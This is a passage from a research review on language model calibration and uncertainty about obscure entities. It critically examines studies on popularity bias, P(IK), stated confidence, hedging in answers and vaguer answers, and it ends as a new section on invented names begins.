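The collapse in accuracy results largely from the study's design. In the "popular trap" condition, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one, and popularity is scaled so that the most popular option in each question scores 1. The right answer can never score highest, so a model that picks an option scoring above 0.7 is almost certain to be wrong. On one of the four question sets, accuracy in this condition was 0.46 for low-popularity choices, 0.57 for medium and 0.035 for high. The finding that 99.8% of errors on questions the models could answer without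 options went to a more popular option also means little, because every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

A better test compares the errors caused by popular wrong options with those caused by random ones. Popular options did not cause more errors for the open models, whose average accuracy was 43.8% with popular options and 42.5% with random ones. The researchers suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Stronger models, which were tested on only one question set, did make more errors with popular options. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Popularity can therefore pull a model toward a wrong answer, but the effect is far smaller than the drop from 0.45 to 0.03 suggests.

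The study's correction, which lowers the probability of popular options, also needs careful interpretation. It raised average accuracy in the trap condition from 43.8% to 75.8%, but a rule that always picked the least popular option, without using the question, would score 100% there. When the wrong options were random, the correction raised average accuracy by 7 percentage points.

### Perplexity on head and tail entities

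Some studies measure how predictable a text is to a model instead of how probable the model's answer is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A higher perplexity means a less predictable text, and a perplexity of 100 means the geometric mean probability is 0.01.

Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, computed the perplexity of names alone, such as London or Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist. They separated well-known (head) entities from obscure (tail) ones by the number of Wikidata statements about each, and limited the tail to entities with an article in only one of English, Spanish and Italian. Tail names had higher perplexity in all six open models tested, and in most cases the difference was statistically significant. This shows that the models retain some information about how often a name appeared in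 training, which they need in order to recognize obscurity. Training nearly guarantees this result, since a language model learns to assign higher probabilities to text it sees more often. An unusual spelling would also raise a name's perplexity.

They then gave the models facts about each entity and asked for a short description in one of the three languages. In five of the six models, descriptions of tail entities had higher average perplexity than those of head entities, such as 134.5 against 74.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 138.7 against 88.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-3-12B was the exception, with 455.6 for the tail and 797.5 for the head. A few extreme texts can shift average perplexity a lot, so this exception may not mean much. On items where people, rather than translation software, had written the reference description, all six models had higher perplexity on the tail, including Gemma-3-12B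 (448 against 350).

Because the prompt supplied the facts, this task doesn't test a model's knowledge of the entity. The values are also surprisingly high for text that a model has just written from a prompt, so the calculation probably left out the prompt. If so, the gap may mostly reflect the rare names in the descriptions. The result is better evidence that models register rare names than that they are less sure of their claims about people with those names.

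### Correlations, proxies and older models

Popular and obscure entities differ in other ways besides how often a model has read about them. Popular entities' names may be easier to represent in tokens, and facts about them may be easier to guess. Ni and colleagues did not vary how often their models met an entity in training, so they can't rule out these differences as causes of their results. Kandpal and colleagues removed documents and retrained a model, but they measured accuracy. The study of countries varied entity frequency in both synthetic and natural text, but it tested comparisons between two entities, not the probability of a factual answer.

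The results also depend on which entities are chosen. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for individual spans of text, including spans in biographies, reports average uncertainty of 0.48 for tail entities and 0.16 for head entities in its full training data. In a sample divided by popularity, the average for every group was between 0.29 and 0.32. Its tail also includes anyone with fewer than 10,000 page views a month, which is broad enough to include many people a large model has learned a lot about.

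Ni and colleagues had to estimate training exposure by matching names in Wikipedia. They dropped films and songs when a relevant name appeared in more than 6,000 articles, because a search for "Queen" finds monarchs as well as the band. They also dropped every question for which any model gave an empty answer or named something absent from Wikidata. Together these filters cut the songs from 2,157 to 852. The second filter removed some of the most relevant cases, in which a model had no answer or made up an entity.

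The choice of models also limits these findings. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and the largest of the 22 open models in the multiple-choice study has 32 billion parameters. Most commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so outside researchers mostly have to work from what those models write. For this reason, the multiple-choice study could test Claude and Gemini only on which option they chose.

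## Asking the model how sure it is

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, even if its developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. There are four common ways to ask, shown here with a question about José García Castro's birthplace.

| Way of asking | Example | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage after answering | "Give your answer, then your confidence from 0 to 100." | The number the model writes |
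| Judgment before answering | "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" | The number or level the model writes |
| P(True) | "Proposed answer: Madrid. Is it true or false?" | The probability the model assigns to "true" |
| P(IK), for "I know" | The question alone, or "Do you know the answer?" | The output of a trained classifier, or the model's reply |

The first method is the most familiar, and OpenAI has used it with its factual benchmark SimpleQA. Like P(True), it concerns a particular answer. The other two methods concern the question, so they come closer to testing whether a model recognizes an obscure entity. Psychologists call this kind of judgment a "feeling of knowing", and *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies the term to language models. Results from one method may not hold for another. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that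 stated percentages and token probabilities measure different things.

### The origin of P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced both measures at Anthropic, using mainly base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They first replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found the same weakness in newer models, which chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time when it was correct, and chose the most popular entity 34% of the time.

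P(True) avoids this problem by presenting one answer at a time. The model answers a question, then is asked to label its own answer true or false. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. Performance on short questions also improved when the prompt included five of the model's own answers. If those answers name five different cities, that is evidence that the model is guessing.

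To train a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained both to predict the label from the question alone. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. A version trained only on trivia scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on completing stories, and its probabilities on new kinds of task were mostly too low.

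The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains on new kinds of task, so they kept the extra layer. Their results show what a model can learn to predict about itself, but an ordinary chatbot may still reply inaccurately when someone asks whether it knows the answer.

In one example about an obscure entity, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. This is the right behavior, but it means that P(IK) measures whether the model can answer with the text it has been given, rather than how familiar the entity is.

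A high P(IK) might also mean only that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.409 on those only A did. P(IK) therefore depends slightly on what the particular model knows. The test can't settle whether P(IK) detects obscurity, because an entity that is rare in one large collection of text is usually rare in another.

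### Trained and prompted judgments

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, compared trained and prompted judgments in ten fairly small open models. Before answering multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, the models predicted their accuracy. When asked for a number, they gave predictions almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, when a classifier read the prediction from the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.73. The two results differ in both the training and the way the prediction was read, so training may not explain the whole gain.

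The training was also less useful than it first appears, because the models' predictions followed accuracy only on questions close to the training data. On more distant topics, they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one option, whether or not it was right. After training on some medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B made predictions about other medical topics that correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its predictions were far too high on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues did not vary popularity, but this failure would matter for obscure entities if a model always guesses the same famous city.

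*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that updating models with new knowledge was not enough to keep their judgments of what they knew in line with what they could answer. Training those judgments separately helped. According to a survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), models are also poor at adjusting their confidence based on their past performance, a limitation that the research it cites did not find in people.

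The term P(IK) can be confusing here. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it for the share of 20 sampled answers that are correct, which measures what the model can answer and does not involve self-assessment.

### Rating knowledge of bacterial species

In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 real bacterial species as "Extensive", "Moderate", "Limited" or "NA" (unknown). They then compared the ratings with each species' popularity, measured by the number of Google results for its name. *Escherichia coli* had 118 million results, while *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had four.

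GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.704 with the counts, compared with 0.362 for GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, while GPT-4 did so for 111. All 22 models gave the same rating to only 91 species. Some of the disagreement came from the names, such as recent reclassifications and variant Latin spellings.

These correlations show that the ratings contain information about popularity, but the calculation leaves out every "NA", the response that marked a species as unknown to the model. The prompt also defined the levels partly by how much research exists. "Limited", for example, meant fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. A model could therefore choose a level by estimating how well studied a species is, without assessing how much information it could give about that species. Mozafari and colleagues explicitly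 asked for this kind of estimate by having OLMo score each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000.

To see whether the ratings predicted accuracy, Münch and colleagues asked about traits such as cell shape and whether a species can move, without allowing "I don't know" as an answer. Average accuracy, weighted equally across the possible answers for each trait, rose only slightly with the rating, from 72.6% for species rated "Limited" to 76.2% for "Moderate" and 79.7% for "Extensive". One likely reason the differences are small is that a model can often infer a trait from the genus, which is part of the name, even if it has learned little about the species.

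The usefulness of the ratings also depended on the trait. Keeping only species rated "Extensive" raised accuracy on Gram staining, a standard laboratory classification, from 69.5% to 98.1%. It made almost no difference for movement and lowered accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments by 7 percentage points.

The researchers also tested 57 models on 200 invented names. Fifty were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and 50 were Latin-sounding inventions, such as *Solispira lumina*. The rest combined a real genus with an invented species name, or the reverse. Models correctly chose "NA" in 66% of cases and claimed some knowledge in 34%. GPT-5-nano falsely claimed knowledge in 0.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 2.5% and Llama-3.2-3B in 92%.

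Many of the models' claims to know invented species were modest. On their project's web page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues report that the leading models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of at most 0.5% of the invented species, while the weakest models did so for about 65%.

The wording of the prompt mattered for at least one weak model. Llama-3-8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species with the shortest prompt. A longer prompt with an instruction to reply "NA" to unrecognized names barely lowered the figure (97.5%), but one that also defined each level in detail lowered it to 74%.

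A model could pass the invented-name test by choosing "NA" too often. GPT-5-nano, which had the best result, also gave "NA" to about twice as many real species as other models did. A correlation that excludes "NA" answers can't show whether those species were the most obscure.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across six sets of questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. These averages omit 54 responses in which models wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the analysis plan had no rule for scoring them.

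One of the sets, LifeEval, has questions whose difficulty can be controlled. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real chance. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have long found that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect.

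The pattern appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Between the two ranges, accuracy changed by 82 percentage points and confidence by only 46. As a simplification, suppose that the relationship is a straight line:

confidence = a + b × accuracy

overconfidence = confidence − accuracy = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

If b is less than 1, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises. A line through the two LifeEval averages gives b = 0.56 and a = 29%, so the models would be overconfident when their accuracy is below about 66% and underconfident above it.

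The model described earlier that always reports 60% is the extreme case, with b = 0, so the hard-easy effect is mainly a sign of poor discrimination. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, since a model that only partly detects a question's difficulty can only partly adjust its confidence.

Individual models differed widely. The researchers measured how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty and 1 means it doesn't change with difficulty at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, GPT-4o 0.60 and Claude Haiku 3 almost exactly 1. The correlation between confidence and the real chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others.

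### Asking for confidence separately

Answering a question before rating confidence may raise the rating. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) cites research in which models were biased toward their own earlier choices. It also cites findings that stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100% and takes few distinct values, which limits how well it can rank questions.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used separate prompts to get a model's answers and its confidence. One prompt asked the model to answer ten science questions, and another showed it the same questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on high school, college and expert questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting responses by confidence.

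On expert chemistry questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 48.5 points when it gave a confidence with each answer. The error fell to 30.6 when GPT-4o answered ten questions and then estimated its score in the same reply, and to 16.1 when the estimate was requested separately. For the other two models, estimating a score over ten questions made little difference by itself, but requesting the estimate separately cut the error by more than half.

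Separate requests often made calibration worse on easy questions. On college biology, where the models got about 90% right, calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points for Llama-3-70B and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude 3 Sonnet. These two models' confidence changed little with difficulty under either method. Separate requests mostly lowered their confidence on easy and hard questions alike, which improves calibration only when a model is overconfident. GPT-4o's confidence became more sensitive to difficulty with separate requests.

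The paper reports that separation reduced GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58%, but its averages for GPT-4o and Claude appear to be swapped. Averaging GPT-4o's nine results gives a fall from 23.2 to 13.2 points, or 43%. The method also produces one number for ten questions, so it can't identify which of them concerns an obscure entity.

Xu and colleagues found that models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, although their accuracy was similar in both roles.

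### The Dunning-Kruger study

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) looked for a similar pattern in four models, each answering 6,000 questions from four benchmarks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had the lowest accuracy, 23.3%, with an average confidence of 95.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 75.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 86.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 80.9%, but its average confidence was 99.5%.

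Overconfidence is stated confidence minus accuracy, so if every model states high confidence, the least accurate one will be the most overconfident. Four models are also too few to establish a trend, and the best calibrated of them was not the most accurate.

Some of the data look faulty. Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on HellaSwag, where random guessing among the four options would get 25%, so its answers may have been misread during scoring. The study also reports a standard deviation of 41 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence, but scores between 0 and 100 that average 86 can have a standard deviation of at most about 35.

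Comparing answers within each model is more relevant to obscure entities. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 across the four models. If those figures are sound, a user could learn very little from a model's stated confidence about which of its answers to trust.

### From difficulty to obscurity

Most of these studies do not vary entity popularity, as the table shows. The table includes the work of Ni and colleagues, who measured answer probability instead of stated confidence.

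| Study | What differs between the cases compared | Does entity popularity vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Münch and colleagues | Google results for each species | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | Wikipedia coverage of films, songs and players | Yes |
| *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* | Page views of the answer options | Only for the options |
| Michael and colleagues | Question set and, in LifeEval, the range allowed | No, difficulty only |
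| Xu and colleagues | Educational level and subject | No, difficulty only |
| Yax and colleagues | Topic and its distance from the training data | No |
| Ghosh and Panday | Model and benchmark | No |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Task, model and supporting text | No |

None of these studies compares a model's stated percentage confidence with its accuracy across head and tail entities. The bacterial study comes closest, but its confidence levels have no numerical values, so we can't tell whether "Moderate" is too high.

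The answer probabilities that Ni and colleagues measured suggest that models become more overconfident on harder questions, as the hard-easy pattern predicts, but not underconfident on easy ones. Llama-3-8B's overconfidence, for example, grew from 18 points on films to 47 on the less popular basketball players. Even ChatGPT was slightly overconfident about films, which it nearly always got right. Badhe and colleagues cite a similar proposed law, in which errors rise as popularity falls but confidence doesn't fall in proportion. However, the arithmetic mean of token probabilities tends to be high, so stated percentages might show a different result.

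There is also reason to expect stated confidence to respond less to obscurity than to difficulty. The difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording, because a 1-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year range. "In what city was he born?" is worded the same way for Pelé and for a reserve goalkeeper, so only the name indicates that the question about the goalkeeper is harder.

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) shows that a question's apparent difficulty can be a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly when the subject is unfamiliar. On French trivia, models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. On the topics hardest for the models, five French speakers' accuracy also fell gradually with difficulty, but the models stayed near chance even on beginner questions. A model that judged such questions by how hard they look would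 be most overconfident on the simplest ones.

Models' ratings of difficulty are often weak. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study using a graduate economics exam, models recognized the very hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely tracked their own success. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) adds that a model can become more reliable by lowering its confidence on questions that seem difficult, without knowing what it knows. That strategy would help little with a question about an obscure player's birthplace, because the question doesn't seem difficult.

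## Whether the wording of answers becomes less assertive on rare subjects

Most people who ask a chatbot about an obscure footballer don't also ask how sure it is. They see only the answer, and its wording affects whether they rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard trivia questions about national capitals, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it opened with a plain statement such as "The answer is". When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

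A model could become less assertive about a rare subject by hedging ("He was probably born in Madrid") or by giving a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true ("He was born in Spain"). Researchers have mostly studied hedging, and have mostly compared wrong answers with right ones instead of rare entities with popular ones.

### Scoring assertiveness

Most later work uses a measure of decisiveness from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They divide a response into separate assertions and score each from 0 to 1, according to how probable a reader would think it is, judging only by the response. A plain statement scores close to 1, and adding "I think" lowers the score. Another language model, Gemini Ultra, assigned the scores.

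They then compare decisiveness with the model's consistency. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that do not contradict the original. The comparison gives a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all assertions in the response

Suppose a model names Madrid as José García Castro's birthplace, then names other cities in 14 of 20 further answers. Its confidence in Madrid is 1 − 14/20, or 0.3. The table uses made-up but plausible values for decisiveness to show how the wording would change the score.

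| Answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was born in Madrid." | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "He was probably born in Madrid." | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "He may have been born in Madrid." | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The score ignores whether the answer is true, so it misses wrong guesses that a model makes consistently. If the model named Madrid all 21 times, stating that answer without a hedge would be perfectly faithful even if he was born elsewhere. Yona and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model may be unable to tell its true answers from its false ones. If its hedges then had to match its accuracy, it would have to hedge everything equally, whereas its own inconsistency is always available as a guide.

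To compare models, they sort answers into ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that always answers without hedging has a decisiveness of 1, and its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands. They therefore use 0.5 as the baseline.

However, a model can beat this baseline without recognizing which entities are obscure. If it hedged every answer equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score 0.75. Such a model resembles the one that reports 60% confidence on every question. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 may reflect well-placed hedges or just more of them, so the correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative.

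### Default wording and hedging on request

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 932 PopQA questions and an equal number of real user queries. With a standard prompt asking for a full answer of at most one sentence, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Their scores on PopQA were between 0.52 and 0.54. The researchers did not divide the questions by popularity, but with no hedging in any answer, the models could not have hedged more on obscure entities than on famous ones.

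Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70. GPT-4's score rose from 0.53 to 0.58, and to 0.63 when the prompt included examples. But decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, since the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and plainly stated others even when their answers varied. Asking for hedges can also change the answer itself. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, one model plainly named Harold Pinter, but with the hedging prompt it wrote that the screenwriter was probably Alex van Warmerdam.

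Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Scores on PopQA ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 without instructions to express uncertainty, and from 0.53 to 0.72 with the best of four simple prompts for each model. When the researchers added hedges to 300 PopQA answers, the 2024 scoring method had a correlation of 0.21 with human ratings of those hedges, compared with 0.67 for their own method. Small differences between the 2024 scores therefore mean little, though the complete absence of hedges doesn't depend on the scoring method.

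The researchers got better results from prompts that described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. In four models, these prompts raised PopQA scores from 0.51–0.60 to 0.63–0.75. Roughly half or more of the gain remained without the description. No PopQA score was above 0.75, the value that uniform hedging would achieve, so the scores alone can't show that the models learned where to hedge. Human judges did prefer the responses to those from a simple hedging prompt, with a win rate of 83%.

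Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, use more hesitant language, but this may be a matter of style. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's steps fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, estimated from token probabilities, rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. Prompts that had helped other models express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference for reasoning models.

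The questions covered mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks, so the study doesn't measure how models react to rare names. It suggests caution about treating doubt in a model's reasoning as a sign that it has recognized an obscure entity. The result also depends on how confidence is estimated. Across whole reasoning texts, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling, the approach used in the two earlier studies.

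### Hedges in wrong and right answers

Faithfulness compares wording with a model's consistency, but a user cares more about whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a preregistered study of five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The 142 questions covered general trivia, school geography, common misconceptions and clinical knowledge, plus two on law. The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention uncertainty. Two of the researchers judged the replies.

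The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, with the share ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But hedging was only a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The 75.3% figure probably overstates how bluntly the models wrote. The scoring had three levels, and the middle one combined plain statements with mild qualifiers such as "likely". Only 2.1% of wrong answers used strong words such as "definitely". The levels were also hard to tell apart. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, then agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

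Each question also had a version that left out its subject, which gave the models even less information than an unfamiliar name would. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases and answered the rest. They hedged in 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for the complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

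The study compares hedging rates only between wrong and right answers and between complete and incomplete questions, not between rare and popular entities. It does separate specialist questions from general ones, and the models got more of the specialist ones wrong (57.4% against 34.0%). But many of the specialist questions concern popular misconceptions, which are difficult without being obscure.

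Suppose that a model gets 95% of head questions and 25% of tail questions right, as in the earlier example, and that its hedging depends only on whether an answer is wrong. By a rough calculation from the rates that Sadi and colleagues found, it would hedge about 12% of its answers on head entities and 21% on tail entities. A researcher would easily detect this difference over thousands of answers. But a user with a single answer about a footballer would learn very little from whether it was hedged, since about four out of five answers about obscure players would still carry no hedge.

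### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, a user could learn what it means. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests for this consistency in 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers instructed the models to hedge when uncertain and used 11 sets of questions, including PopQA. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by repeated sampling, over all the sentences containing it. For example, if "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7.

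Within one set of questions, these values predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When the researchers applied values from one set to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges had similar values. For GPT-5, the standard deviation within a set was about 16% of the average, so if the average were 0.7, most hedges would fall within roughly 0.1 of it.

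Most of the models ranked their hedges much less consistently across sets of questions when plain statements were left out of the ranking. With plain statements included as a category, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings on different sets had an average correlation of 0.86, and Qwen3-32B's had one of 0.88. Without them, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. The correlation for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not fall. For most of the models, then, a reader can learn something from whether an answer contains a hedge but little from which hedge it is.

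Liu and Cohan did not separate rare from popular entities, but they found that, for most models, confidence when using a given hedge tended to be higher on sets of questions where the model was more accurate. If the same holds within a set, a model that says "I think" when naming a birthplace would give less consistent answers for a reserve goalkeeper than for Pelé. Users would miss this difference, as would researchers who only counted hedges.

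### Vaguer answers about rare entities

Earlier in 2024, before their work on hedging, Yona, Aharoni and Geva studied vaguer answers in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. Unlike the hedging work, this paper compared entities by popularity. It begins with an example in which ChatGPT gave the birth date of the economist Mark Bils as 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was the same each time, and it was correct. ChatGPT could have given just the year, but it kept adding a day and month that it could only guess.

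One dataset contains 12,452 questions, each with several correct answers ordered from exact to vague. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. Accepting the vaguer answers barely raised the models' measured accuracy, because the models rarely gave them. By default, the models named a particular town or date whether or not it was right.

Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a language model state what the answers had in common. Three dates in 1958 became "1958", and answers with nothing meaningful in common became "I don't know". This raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare entities. Accuracy fell steeply as entities became rarer when only the exact answer counted, but it leveled off when the researchers used this method and also accepted vaguer answers. They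 conclude that models know something about rare entities, but in less detail.

The conclusion is plausible, but some of the effect occurs because vaguer answers are easier to guess. A name alone often suggests the country, and "an economist" fits far more people than "Friedrich Hayek". The researchers checked 124 questions by hand and found a few vague answers that anyone could give from the question alone, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. They did not count answers that a model could guess from the name. An added procedure also produced the vaguer answers, so they show that a model's samples contain usable information about its uncertainty, but not that the model uses it.

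### The Gricean retreat

In a later experiment, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) looked inside models for the information the models would need to become vaguer by themselves. Their paper, *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, uses "retreat" for a move from a specific claim to a more general one. For example, a speaker who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper might call him "an Australian" instead of guessing his home town. "Gricean" refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires but assert only what they have grounds for.

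The experiment used Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could check which names appeared in the training data. They turned about 4,500 facts of eight types, including birthplaces, company headquarters and athletes' positions, into unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". Other versions of each sentence added one or more sentences of background.

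Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then invented replacement names of a similar origin, such as Australian-sounding names for Peiper. For each type of fact, the researchers counted how often a sample of 1,000 names, half real and half invented, appeared in The Pile. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type, while the median invented name appeared between zero and two times. Most of the invented names were therefore new or nearly new to the models, though the researchers did not check each one.

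They next trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, to tell real names from invented ones using the activity at the last token of the name. Its AUROC was generally above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best just before the middle layers. It did worse in the smallest models and on the questions about people's birthplaces and places of death, perhaps because more of those invented names appeared in The Pile. The probe may also have relied on differences in style between real names and names written by Gemma, although matching the names' origins should have reduced these differences.

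A second probe, tested on the models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, predicted whether the next words would be specific or generic. It used the activity just before the completion and did well in the later layers, which is less surprising because the activity at that point largely determines the next word.

The same two models still completed the great majority of sentences with specific names, for both real and invented people. These completions were often right for real people, but no specific birthplace can be right for an invented person, so the safe completion is a generic one such as "his hometown". A language model labeled the completions, and it agreed with human annotators on 87.4% of labels for specificity and 94.1% of labels for consistency with the true answer.

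A model might give a specific completion only because its first word committed it to one. To rule this out, Srinivas and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to finished completions. The smaller models assigned higher probability to correct generic completions than to incorrect specific ones, while the larger models did the reverse. Adding background about the person strengthened the preference for specific completions, even though the background contained no information about the answer.

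This direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar names shows a signal inside the models that does not affect their wording. But these are base models, and writers nearly always name a place after "was born in", so Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts that the models will too. The result therefore can't show how an assistant would behave after training to be truthful. The scoring also classed any named entity as specific, so a model that answered "Australia" instead of naming the state of Victoria might get no credit for being less specific.

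### Training models to leave out uncertain detail

Post-trained models can learn to give vaguer answers directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), Ellinger and Groh trained four models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, mainly on questions about when and where people were born and died. They sampled 20 answers to each question and looked for the most specific detail that at least 16 of them shared. If the dates differed but at least 16 gave the year 1879, the model learned to answer "1879". If the answers had too little in common, it learned to reply "I don't know".

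Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points. Much of that gain could come from always giving only the year, since a year is right more often than a full date. Ellinger and Groh therefore compared each trained model with its original answers cut back to the single level of detail that scored best, such as the year. Using a score that rewards detail and penalizes errors, they found that the trained models still did better in several cases, so these models were usefully varying the level of detail from question to question.

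On three other sets of questions, all four trained models gave vaguer answers more often when the original model had assigned its answer a low probability. Models tend to assign lower probabilities to their answers about obscure entities, so the training might make those answers vaguer too. The researchers did not test this, and the people in their training questions all come from a Wikipedia list of especially important biographies.

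## Tests with names that refer to nothing

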